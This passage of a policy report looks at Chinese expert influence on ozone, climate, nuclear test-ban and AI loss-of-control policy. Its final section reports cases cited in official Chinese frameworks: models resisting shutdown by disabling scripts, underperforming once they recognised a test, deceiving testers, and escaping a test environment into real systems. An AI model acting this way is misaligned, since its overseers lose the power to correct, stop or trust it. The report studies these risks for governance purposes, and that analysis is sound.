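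These motives explain fairly well why Xi was open to a big climate promise in 2020, but less well why he chose carbon neutrality, which state media had hardly mentioned, over an earlier emissions peak. The Tsinghua work could account for that choice. Two activists who had worked with Xie told Bloomberg that an earlier peak would have provoked a backlash from officials, whereas a distant goal with a slow start met less resistance.

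### After the pledge

The slow start left room for more coal power. In 2024 China began building about 95 gigawatts of it, the most in nearly a decade. New plants don't necessarily increase emissions, because operators can leave them idle when wind and sunshine are plentiful, but their owners and local governments will want them to run. Experts have helped the coal industry too. After China joined the Paris climate agreement, influential academics endorsed a campaign to fit coal plants with supposedly low-emission technology, and Bloomberg reports that their support helped the industry justify building more.

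In September 2025 Xi set a target of cutting China's net greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. This was China's first promise of an absolute cut across the whole economy, but it set no limit on the peak. A 10% cut from a peak of 106 units would leave more than 95, while a 7% cut from a peak of 100 would leave 93. As with the CFC baseline, higher emissions before the cut make the target easier to meet.

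China's carbon dioxide emissions were roughly flat from early 2024 to the end of 2025. Estimates for 2025 range from a fall of 0.3% to a rise of 0.4%, which is too close to zero to show that the peak has passed. Huge additions of solar and wind power account for much of the levelling-off. Some of the rest came from a slump in construction, which reduced demand for steel and cement but was not planned as climate policy.

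### How the two cases fare on the four tests

| Test | Joining the ozone treaty, 1991 | The 2060 pledge, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the experts' view come first? | Yes; Tang's research began in 1984 | Yes within China, though the EU already had a neutrality goal |
| Is there a traceable route? | Yes, from Tang to Song Jian, but only as far as sending observers | Yes, to Han Zheng, mostly on one anonymous source's word; not to Xi |
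| Was the content distinctive? | No; negotiators abroad set the limits, and Chinese ministries wanted the Fund | Weakly; neutrality was an international idea, and the origin of the date is disputed |
| Did the state accept a cost? | Some, but the Fund paid much of it and staying out would have hurt exports | Potentially a very large one, mostly after 2035 |

Chinese scientists probably helped to put ozone on the agenda but had little effect on the terms. They seem to have had more influence on climate. The Tsinghua group may have affected both the design and the timing of the goal, and its cost estimate addressed what worried leaders most. *China's Participation in Global Governance on Climate Mitigation* also argues that Chinese experts helped to change the country's position. But the more closely policy followed Xi's personal wishes, the harder it is to separate advice that changed his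 mind from advice that helped him do what he already wanted. A record of what Han told Xi in the summer of 2020, and of what date Xie's report contained, would be better evidence on this than later interviews.

### Would the same things work for AI?

| | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts | Strong by the late 1980s | Strong on the cause, weaker on remedies | Weak on how likely loss of control is |
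| Measurable harm | Yes, and foreigners can measure it | Yes | Partly, through tests and incidents |
| Substitutes | Available within a few years | Available and getting cheaper | No equally capable system of proven safety |
| Payments to China | The Multilateral Fund | Mainly profits from clean-energy exports | None on offer |
| Strategic rivalry | Slight | Moderate | Intense |

The ministries that opposed the ozone treaty had to argue about money because they could not credibly dispute the chemistry. A Chinese ministry that opposed limits on AI would have an easier job, because it could quote respected scientists who think loss of control is unlikely or far off. That could leave the leadership unsure whether there was a problem worth paying to address.

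An even bigger difference is in what outsiders can measure. Stations in South Korea and Japan could detect illegal CFC-11 from Shandong without anyone's permission, but no instrument outside China could detect whether a laboratory there had trained a model that resists correction. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a data centre holds and how much electricity it uses, but to find out what its models will do, they need someone with access to the models.

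AI also has no equivalent of the replacement chemicals in refrigerators, which few owners noticed. A company that swapped its best model for a safer but weaker one would lose customers. Some safety research might avoid this trade-off, since an AI agent that reliably follows instructions is also a better product. If safer models sold better, China's AI companies could gain from safety rules, as its solar manufacturers gained from climate policy, and come to favour them. Testing for rare disasters has less commercial appeal, because it mostly adds expense and delay.

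It is hard to see who would pay China to slow its AI development. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and could in theory relax those limits in return for safety measures, but that would give China more of what it needs to build more powerful AI. Trade rules look more promising. Refrigerator exports gave one Chinese ministry a reason to support the ozone treaty, and if large foreign markets required independent safety tests, Chinese AI exporters might similarly ask Beijing to recognise those tests. The pressure would be weaker on a company that sold mainly within China, or on a military laboratory.

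Rivalry may matter most. A country that cheated on the ozone treaty gained slightly cheaper foam, which made its neighbours no less secure. But a country might gain a military advantage by secretly training more powerful AI, and its rivals would have to plan for that possibility even if nobody was cheating. Pfluger doubted that the Montreal Protocol was a template even for other environmental treaties. On rivalry, at least, nuclear weapons are a closer match for AI, because a government that follows advice to hold back on either may leave itself weaker than an enemy.

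## Did weapons scientists change China's nuclear arms control policy?

China stopped testing nuclear weapons in July 1996 and two months later signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. Chinese weapons scientists had by then been discussing arms control with American scientists for eight years. But the weapons laboratories mostly argued that China was not ready for the treaty, so these talks probably did not lead the scientists to persuade the leadership to sign. The laboratories' clearest effect on policy was to get China to test faster before a ban.

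### The claim for the superpowers

The idea that experts can restrain nuclear arms comes mainly from American and Soviet history. Adler traces the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, to a group of American scientists and strategists. They had concluded that effective defences could be dangerous. If one country could stop most of its rival's missiles, the rival would build more, and in a crisis either side might be tempted to strike first. Soviet leaders initially thought it absurd to restrict defence. In Adler's account, the American government adopted the experts' argument and the Soviets gradually accepted it.

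The main objection is that both governments had other reasons to want the treaty. The Soviet Union was behind in missile defence technology, and the treaty let it avoid an expensive race that it might lose. President Nixon, who signed the treaty, put little weight on scientific advice. He dissolved his science advisory committee the next year, after some of its members had opposed his missile defence plans.

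Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) emphasizes scientists who worked across borders, notably through the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists had met since 1957. Evangelista argues that Soviet participants took home ideas about test bans and missile defence. They had few ways to reach the leadership, but ideas that did reach it could quickly become policy. Critics reply that the scientists' influence depended on who was in charge. Soviet scientists had much more success under Mikhail Gorbachev, who already wanted to cut military spending because the economy was failing.

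Scientists' technical judgements may also follow their governments' interests. In 1959 the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky led the American side in technical talks on detecting nuclear tests in space. Whenever the delegations disagreed, the Soviet scientists thought detection would be easier than the Americans did, and each side's view suited its own government. Panofsky later called the attempt to separate science from politics "essentially a failure". He still went to Beijing in 1988 to start similar talks with China's bomb makers.

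### How China's arms control experts emerged

Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's nuclear weapons project, was the key person on the Chinese side. Zuoyue Wang (2019), in *Controlled Exchanges*, recounts that in 1963 Premier Zhou Enlai asked Zhu to assess a new treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Zhu called his report "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam". He argued that the superpowers had already done most of the tests they needed and could do the rest underground, while China had not yet exploded its first bomb and needed to start in the open air.

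In 1986 Deng Xiaoping decided that China would stop testing in the atmosphere, overruling the weapons programme's leaders. Zhu and his colleagues realised that diplomacy could suddenly restrict their work. They expected the United States, which had little left to learn from tests, to push for a complete ban. They therefore first took an interest in arms control largely to protect the weapons programme, although Wang thinks some may also have wanted it for its own sake.

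Panofsky could reach these scientists because he was advising China on a particle collider. On 23 May 1988 he spoke to about 30 of them, including Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. Zhu stayed away, but T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate who knew both men, arranged a lunch for them. That October a delegation from the US National Academy of Sciences held its first formal talks with a Chinese group that included Hu Side and Du Xiangwan. Both worked at an institute of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, and Hu later ran the academy.

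Hu made a good technical case against a partial ban that would still allow tests of up to 10 kilotons. The primary, the smaller fission bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb, usually yields less than that, so designers could keep testing the most difficult part of the weapon. Hu instead wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their tests to between one and three a year. This would have restrained them far more than China, which averaged between one and two.

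The Chinese scientists did not speak freely in the talks. Zhu had to get permission for the meetings from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Hu recalled in 2012 that his team reported to Zhu every night, and that Zhu suggested questions to ask and opinions to express. This is unusually good evidence that foreign scientists had a route to senior Chinese officials, but it also means that what the Chinese scientists said in the meetings is poor evidence of what they privately believed.

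Zhu also built up the field at home. He expanded the staff working on arms control, had students trained in the physics of arms control, and in 1991 became chairman of a new Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, whose members were all government employees. American foundations paid for some specialists from the weapons laboratories to study, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Arms Control in China Today* reports that these specialists later rose through the bureaucracy. In 1997 the foreign ministry created an arms control department under Sha Zukang, who had led China's test ban delegation.

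The community was still active in 2015, when Pacific Forum's *The Ninth China-US Dialogue on Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* (2015) listed Hu first among the Chinese participants. But its members do not all reason the same way. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* describes one school that sees nuclear weapons as one of many influences on relations between states, and another that concentrates on the incentives to attack or to enter an arms race. This difference makes them more a profession than an epistemic community by Haas's strict definition.

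### The decision to stop testing

Negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests opened in Geneva in January 1994. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000) describes a fierce argument inside the Chinese government. The military and the weapons laboratories did not oppose the treaty in principle but said that China was "not technically ready". China had carried out about 40 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, which was also spending heavily on ways to check its warheads without exploding them. A ban would preserve this gap, and China's deterrent would look weaker still if the United States built effective missile defences.

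The foreign ministry replied that China's reputation as a responsible great power was at stake. It also argued that signing would help create peaceful conditions for economic growth and encourage the United States and Russia to disarm. The leadership chose to sign, but let the laboratories finish most of their work first:

- 1992: The United States moves towards a complete ban. Zhu and others persuade the Chinese government to launch an accelerated series of tests, as they had in 1986.
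- June 1994: China begins a run of six tests in 25 months, about twice its average rate.
- May 1995: China tests again, and Japan suspends its grant aid in protest.
- January 1996: France finishes its last series, which leaves China as the only country still testing.
- June 1996: China announces that it will stop after one more test, and soon drops its main objections to the treaty.
- 29 July 1996: China carries out the test and declares a moratorium within hours.
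- 24 September 1996: The treaty opens for signature, and China signs.

Other countries put pressure on China. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near China's test site, complained about environmental damage. Many developing countries, whose support China valued, wanted the ban. A Chinese negotiator recalled in China Daily (2014) that the United States had "exerted great pressure upon China". Japan could also offer money, and after the moratorium it began negotiating a package of loans worth about $5.3 billion.

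During the test-ban talks, China demanded the right to "peaceful nuclear explosions", for example to excavate canals. Gill and Medeiros suspect that this demand was partly meant to gain time for more weapons tests, and China dropped it only when its last test was imminent. This timing weakens the case for Panofsky's belief that the scientists' talks had probably helped persuade China to give up peaceful explosions and join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. If the scientists' talks had settled the question by then, China's negotiators would have had little reason to reopen it two years later, except as a delaying tactic.

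Richard Garwin, another American participant, went further and listed China's signature of the test ban among the talks' important achievements. The talks may have helped, but Wang cautions that secrecy and closed Chinese archives make the talks' effect hard to judge.

It is easier to show that Zhu's circle supplied expertise. Zou Yunhua, an army officer and Zhu's assistant, wrote in January 1994 that a complete ban on nuclear tests was inevitable, and then joined China's delegation to the talks in Geneva. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, her later history for CISAC, a Stanford research centre, describes the talks as the first important negotiations on a multilateral disarmament treaty in which China took part from beginning to end. Without people like Zou, Chinese leaders would have had a harder time judging how long they could keep testing and which concessions were safe.

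After China signed the test ban treaty in 1996, its designers could no longer test new warheads by exploding them. Gill and Medeiros call the treaty the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its own weapons capabilities. But China lost less by signing because its final tests had already let it improve its neutron bomb and make smaller warheads. A 1999 report to the US Congress alleged that China had also stolen American warhead designs, which would have reduced the loss further. China denied the allegation.

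### Learning or adaptation?

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston's distinction between adaptation and learning, from *Learning Versus Adaptation* (1996), helps interpret the decision. A state adapts when it changes its methods to protect its existing goals, such as by signing a test ban to avoid losing Japanese aid. It learns when it changes its beliefs about what makes it secure, as it would if it signed because it had concluded that an arms race would endanger it. Johnston judged that China's arms control policy up to then showed mostly adaptation.

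In *Social States* (2008), Johnston argued that contact with foreign officials had led China to accept tighter limits on itself. Through such contact, newcomers to an institution may copy its established members, seek approval and avoid disgrace, or change their minds. Johnston explains the test ban mainly by China's concern for its image. This is consistent with the 1996 argument because, as Foot notes in a review, Johnston thinks that states can cooperate without changing their beliefs.

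Zhu's case is the best evidence for learning. In 1963 he called a test ban a scam, but in 1991 he told American scientists in California that "the military significance of nuclear weapons has been exaggerated". In 1992 he co-wrote a paper warning that new weapons usually start a new round of the arms race. The same year, he and his colleagues urged the government to speed up testing. He may have believed in both views, since a country with few warheads needs each of them to work. However, his 1991 speech was close to China's official policy of never using nuclear weapons first, so he may not have changed his mind very much.

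The evidence for adaptation is better. China kept testing despite worldwide criticism, agreed to stop once it had nearly finished, and justified its decision by citing the national interest. But leaders who had learned to value restraint might also have wanted to finish their tests before giving them up. China's behavior after the pressure eased should help distinguish between the two explanations.

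### Thirty years later

China has never ratified the test ban, but neither has the United States, so this reveals little about Chinese leaders' beliefs. In February 2026 an American official made the still unproven accusation that China had conducted a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The treaty's monitoring organisation had detected two slight tremors near the Chinese test site that day but could not identify their cause, and a Norwegian monitoring group said the event could have been a small earthquake. The alleged explosion was equivalent to only 10 tons of TNT, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), while the monitoring system is designed to detect tests of about 500 tons or more.

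The treaty does not limit the number of weapons, and China's arsenal has grown quickly. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China had about 620 warheads in July 2026. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. China has also built about 320 long-range missile silos in its northern deserts. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

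These figures are uncertain. In 1984 American intelligence projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, which proved far too high. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce today's official American estimate only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, and their satellite images have not shown widespread loading of missiles there. But the silos are visible, and few analysts doubt that the arsenal is growing.

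The tests of the 1990s contributed to this growth by helping China develop a smaller warhead, which now arms the DF-31 family of missiles. The Pentagon believes China has put DF-31s in more than 100 of the new silos. Zhu's advice to test before signing may therefore have helped the current build-up more than his arms control work restrained it.

China's arms control experts have been a community for decades, but they may have had little say in the country's nuclear expansion, the most important decision in their field. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, the analyst Tong Zhao thinks that many experts, and even many top officials, do not know what the government's nuclear strategy is. Zhao attributes the expansion largely to a belief that apparent Chinese weakness was encouraging American assertiveness.

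Its contacts with the United States have also weakened. Joint work between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in 1999 amid accusations of Chinese spying. The US government then spent about $5 million over 15 years on unofficial nuclear dialogues. CGSR (2020) reports that this funding ended in 2019 because Chinese participation was falling and China would not agree to official talks. The two governments met to discuss arms control in November 2023, but China refused to continue, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The Union of Concerned Scientists considers it highly likely that pessimistic assessments by Chinese arms control experts, which reached senior officials, also played a part. If so, the experts helped move policy towards less cooperation.

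In November 2026 Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that their statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, and that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. This may be a real concession or just an omission.

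On balance, China's record since 1996 fits adaptation better than learning. China has apparently kept its promise to stop nuclear testing while expanding its arsenal, which the test ban treaty does not limit. A government that had come to believe arms races were dangerous in themselves would probably have been more reluctant to expand its arsenal, although Chinese leaders could reply that the United States raced first.

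### How the scientists fare on the four tests

Zhu's group gave advice on two separate matters, and the tests produce very different results for them.

| Test | Speeding up the tests, 1986 and 1992 | Signing the ban, 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the experts' view come first? | Yes; they foresaw a ban and asked to test before it | Not clearly; Zou expected a ban, but the laboratories wanted more time |
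| Is there a traceable route? | Yes, through Zhu's senior post in defence technology | Yes, but the same route carried objections |
| Was the content distinctive? | Yes; the tests served particular warhead designs | No; governments negotiated the ban internationally |
| Did the state accept a cost? | Yes, in criticism and suspended Japanese aid | Yes, though the final tests reduced it |

The case also helps show how much influence weapons scientists had when leaders disagreed with them. In China's domestic programmes, they had succeeded with advice that leaders already favoured. This time they had the same prestige and excellent access, but leaders wanted a treaty for which the laboratories were not ready. The scientists won a delay but could not stop China from signing. Their prestige seems to have strengthened their bargaining position without giving them a veto, which broadly fits Sebenius's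 account of expert influence.

### What carries over to AI

A country that is behind has reason to distrust a freeze, whatever its scientists think of the danger. Zhu complained in 1963 that the leading powers wanted to stop just after they had got what they needed. Chinese officials could say the same of an American proposal to limit the training of frontier AI. The test ban suggests that China might still accept such a limit, but only after its developers had reached a level the leadership considered sufficient. A burst of large training runs during negotiations would therefore not prove that China was negotiating in bad faith.

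A limit on AI would be harder to enforce than a halt to nuclear tests. Everyone who could conduct a Chinese nuclear test worked for the state, so an order from the top was enough to stop the tests. Companies build most of China's frontier models, and they have customers, investors and foreign rivals. The Party could order them to stop, but it would need to know what each of them was doing. However, AI scientists in companies and universities can publish their work and meet foreigners without asking the Central Military Commission, so their warnings may be better evidence of what they believe than Hu's statements in 1988.

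An AI limit would also have to apply to something measurable. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion and satellites can photograph missile silos, yet experts still argue over a possible test in 2020 and over how many silos are loaded. AI capability is harder to measure because better software can get more out of the same chips. Suppose a treaty capped the computing power used to train any one model, and training methods became three times as efficient each year. After two years, a developer could obey the cap and still train a model that would originally have needed nine times as much computing power. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap or limit what models can do, but outsiders cannot measure what models can do from abroad as they measured CFC-11.

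Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more hopeful about the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that concern about AI has already produced modest cooperation on nuclear risks, such as statements on human control, while traditional arms control has stalled. Such statements are much easier to agree on than a cap because neither side has to stop building anything.

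## Have warnings about loss of control entered Chinese AI policy?

Chinese officials now warn about loss of control in technical guidance, policy documents and speeches, but they have written almost none of these warnings into binding rules. The warnings have become much more specific since 2024. Over the same period, nobody appears to have reported a Chinese regulator blocking or delaying a model because people might lose control of it.

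The table gives the main texts in order, plus two earlier ones (from 2021 and 2023) whose wording later drafters reused.

| Date | Text | Issuer | Key wording | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | National AI plan | State Council | "Safe, reliable and controllable" | Sets tasks for ministries |
| September 2021 | Ethical norms for AI | Science ministry's expert committee | AI "always" under human control | None |
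| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Announced by Xi | The same phrase | Diplomatic proposal |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Central Committee | "Establish an AI safety supervision system" | Binds officials |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 | AI may compete with humans for control | None |
| February 2025 | National emergency plan | Central Committee and State Council | AI incidents listed beside earthquakes | Binds officials |
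| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | TC260 and the national computer emergency centre | "Preventing loss of control" | None |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | CAC and other agencies | "Operational loss of control" | Guidance |
| July 2026 | Speech at WAIC, the Shanghai AI conference | Xi | AI "always" under human control | Political, not legal |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | TC260 | AI's "recursive" self-improvement | None |
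| November 2026 | *Qiushi* article | The Party's theory journal | Risks "threatening human survival" | None |

### How the language changed

In its 2017 plan, the State Council wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". Xi used the same three adjectives at the Politburo session of October 2018. Gao Wen lectured at that session, but he was not their source, since they were already in the plan. The plan's drafters worried mainly about jobs, privacy, social ethics and international relations. They came closest to addressing loss of control when they called for research on "robot alienation" (机器人异化), which they did not explain but which could mean robots turning against people.

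In July 2024, the Third Plenum's drafters, led by Xi, addressed AI safety in twelve characters: 建立人工智能安全监管制度, or "establish an AI safety supervision system". The other half of the sentence is about cybersecurity. This slightly weakens Sheehan's argument that the drafters had large-scale threats to the public in mind, since he relied on the text surrounding the clause.

TC260 was more explicit two months later. It published its first framework to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the introduction in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The drafters described a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with humans for control. In Chinese, they wrote only that this "cannot be ruled out". The official English translation omits this qualification, which makes the warning slightly firmer.

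In February 2025 the Party and government issued a new national emergency plan. Zhang and colleagues note that it lists "artificial intelligence security", along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention", and they infer that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. That may be right, but the list also includes network data security, so the planners could have been thinking of a huge data leak. Five months before the plan was issued, Yao and Xue had signed an international statement that called on governments to build institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". But China has had a national emergency plan since 2006, and officials revising it would have looked for new hazards even without the statement.

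Framework 2.0 had a wider group of contributors, including research laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei, according to Sheehan and Singer. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) also credits research organisations and leading companies. The Straits Times reports that the drafters added a warning that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before seizing resources. They proposed that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers prepare "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A stop button would be of little use against a model that had already copied itself elsewhere, which is the scenario the drafters described.

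The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are more modest. The CAC and its partner agencies list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software flaws as a way a product can go wrong. They want developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing an agent's improper behaviour, and users to have the final say over its decisions. A company could pursue these goals without believing that AI might ever threaten humanity.

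TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats part of the danger of losing control of AI as already present. It lists taking resources without permission, deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions among the inherent risks of AI models. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and others that deliberately performed worse once they recognised a test. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and says people should watch whether this outpaces their ability to predict and control it. For this version, TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's own data and technology centre, research institutes and companies, according to the official release notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

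Yet the same drafters call innovation the "first priority". On catastrophic risks, they promise only to "actively study" common principles.

### Whose words did officials use?

Xi's best-known sentence on the subject, "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下), came from Xue Lan's committee of experts. The exact Chinese wording appears in the ethical norms the committee wrote for the science ministry in September 2021. It reappeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023.

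The Initiative's drafters also wanted AI that people can review, supervise, trace and trust (可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖), and the committee had used those four terms in the same order in its 2019 principles. The match on human control alone could be a coincidence, because human control is an obvious thing to ask for. Given both matches, the drafters very probably had the committee's texts to hand.

In 2021 the committee seems to have been thinking mostly about ordinary users. In the same passage, it gave people the right to refuse an AI service, to stop interacting with it and to halt the system at any time. By 2026 officials were applying the phrase to models that might improve themselves. The phrase came from Xue's committee, but the officials' worry about such models may have come from elsewhere.

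The scenario in Framework 1.0 has a more international origin. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 discusses "power-seeking" and describes tests of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin raised similar dangers in their October 2023 paper with Hinton and Bengio. In March 2024, Chinese and foreign scientists meeting in Beijing proposed red lines against AI that copies itself without approval or unduly increases its own power. TC260's drafters could have taken the idea from any of these.

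Self-awareness is the exception, because none of those three texts relies on it. Huang and Gao had listed the "uncontrollability of consciousness" as a source of risk in 2021, which makes self-awareness the best candidate for a distinctively Chinese contribution to the framework. But the idea is also common in science fiction, so the drafters may not have needed a scientist to suggest it.

By 2026 much of the evidence came from abroad. Version 3.0 cites only "industry reports" for the models that resisted shutdown, but its description closely matches an experiment that the American group Palisade Research ran on an OpenAI model and published in 2025. The document's example of a model that escaped its test environment and broke into real systems resembles the OpenAI incident of July 2026. Chinese scientists did not discover these cases, though they may have brought them to the committee's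 attention.

Official texts also share wording. At WAIC Xi asked for close attention to AI's "intrinsic and derivative" risks (内生和衍生风险), which are two of the three categories in TC260's classification. His speechwriters had apparently picked up the committee's terms. TC260 counts escape from human control as a derivative risk, so readers who know the classification would take Xi's phrase to include it. Two months later, the committee opened the preface to version 3.0 of its framework with a sentence from Xi's speech. The framework and the *Qiushi* article also share a long passage on monitoring, early warning, emergency response and human control, probably from the same speech. The speech, the framework and the article are therefore not three independent signs of official concern.

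On 4 July 2026, thirteen days before Xi spoke, Zeng Yi told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, and that AI might cause human extinction, as the news site Guancha reported. Xi's phrase was nearly five years old by then, so this warning was not the source of the phrase. According to a fuller account of the remarks, Zeng also argued that nobody can build a mathematically safe AI and that people should therefore never let AI make their decisions. Official policy is much looser, since the agent guidelines allow AI to make decisions as long as users can overrule it.

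### Who is Qing Yuan?

The strongest wording came in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026. The writer stated that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and risks "threatening human survival" might even appear. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

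The article appeared under the name Qing Yuan (青原), without a job title or institution, and nobody appears to have identified the author publicly. The name may well be a collective pen name. Tsai, a political scientist, explains that Party bodies often publish through writing groups with human-sounding names, usually based on puns. "Zhong Zuwen", for instance, is the name used by the writing group of the Party's Central Organisation Department. Qing Yuan sounds the same as the Chinese for "clear the source", half of an idiom about correcting things at the root. In 2010 a very similar name, Zheng Qingyuan, appeared on a series of major editorials in the *People's Daily*, which the China Media Project (2010) called mysterious. The similarity does not show that the same office wrote the article and the editorials.

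Party members generally treat what *Qiushi* prints as political guidance, according to Table.Media's *National security* (2026). But Qing Yuan's piece ran in a section called "Focus on AI", while the journal regularly opens with an article by Xi. Editors at a Central Committee journal would be unlikely to print a warning about human survival that they expected leaders to reject, and *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage eleven days later. The article is good evidence that officials are now allowed to say this in public, but much weaker evidence that the Politburo believes it, and Qing Yuan announced no new policy.

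The rest of the article is much less alarming. Most of it concerns poor countries' lack of access to AI, slow and scattered international negotiations, and export controls by "individual countries", which clearly means the United States. The writer wants "red lines" but does not say where to draw them, and proposes that international cooperation begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Someone who thought human extinction was likely to happen soon would probably have given the dangers of AI a higher priority.

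Even the translation of Qing Yuan's term, 智能爆发, is uncertain. Chinese writers usually call an intelligence explosion 智能爆炸, and some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The reference to AI developing unexpected goals supports the translation "intelligence explosion".

Chinese readers had recently seen both ideas in news about foreign researchers. In early October DeepTech's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026) reported that Hinton, Bengio and 20 others had warned of an intelligence explosion that could compress a year of AI progress into five weeks. In September the state-run *Global Times* reported a warning by three Anthropic researchers that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026). Qing Yuan may have listened to Yao or Zeng, but could also have written the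 passage from news reports.

### What developers must do

None of the binding rules on Chinese AI developers was written mainly to prevent loss of control.

| Instrument | What it asks of developers | Binding? | Does it address loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | A security assessment and registration for influential public services | Yes | No |
| Generative AI standard, 2025 | Tests of training data and answers | In practice | No |
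| Labelling rules, 2025 | Labels on AI-generated content | Yes | No |
| Ethics review rules, 2023 | Outside review of some highly autonomous systems | Yes | Possibly |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in 2025 | No new AI duty; the state is to strengthen risk monitoring | Yes, but on the state | Not by name |
| Emergency response guide, 2025 | Monitoring, and plans for four levels of incident | No | Only indirectly |
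| Agent guidelines, 2026 | The ability to detect, interrupt and reverse bad behaviour | Guidance | Yes, in a narrow sense |
| Companies' safety commitments, 2024–25 | Safety tests before release, including "alignment checks" | No | Partly |

The content tests have precise pass marks. Under the technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024, the forerunner of the national standard, a tester draws at least 300 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless questions, so a chatbot that refuses everything would fail. No Chinese rule appears to set a comparable pass mark for obeying an order to stop or for not deceiving testers.

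The Interim Measures also do not cover the models that matter most for recursive self-improvement. Suppose a company in Beijing trains a model to design its successor and lets only its own engineers use it. The company would not have to register the model or submit an assessment, because it offers no service to the public. People could therefore lose control of an AI system during its development, before any Chinese regulator had a legal duty to examine it. The ethics review rules might apply to such a project, but nobody seems to have reported a review that stopped a frontier model.

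Chinese regulators do enforce the AI rules they care about. The CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI. The campaign's targets included unregistered services and tools for faking people's faces and voices, but it did not address the risk of AI escaping human control.

Testing is less developed. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged that China still lacked routine specialist tests for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Another official, Li Yangchun, described a plan in the same article to combine companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Spot checks could make a big difference because companies would no longer be the only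 judges of their own models, but the framework cannot compel anyone to accept one.

California has gone further than China in law, although American national leaders say less about loss of control than Xi does. Since January 2026, the state's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, including models that evade their developers' control. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar duty for China. They argue that it would fit the country's existing emergency system, which starts with prevention and early warning. They also see the numerical limits in the content standard as proof that Chinese regulators are willing to set such thresholds.

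The planned AI law is unlikely to fill the gap soon, since officials were still researching it in August 2026. Research normally comes before a formal draft, and the legislature's standing committee usually reads a bill three times, often over a year or more. A general AI law before 2028 looks improbable unless officials have an undisclosed advanced draft. In its 2017 plan, the State Council hoped for an initial set of AI laws and regulations by 2025, but it got several regulations and no general law.

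### Do warnings turn into rules?

A sceptic would say that all these statements are easy to make. TC260 can add a page about models that resist shutdown without delaying any products. Xi can promise human control at a conference whose main purpose is to promote Chinese AI. The warnings may even reduce the pressure for rules if scientists who see their concerns in an official document feel they have succeeded.

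Sheehan and Singer reply that China tends to turn such guidance into technical standards and regulation faster than the United States does. They also doubt that the framework is mainly meant to impress foreign audiences. The CAC released it in 2025 during a domestic cybersecurity week, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week, and China took a different AI initiative to the Assembly.

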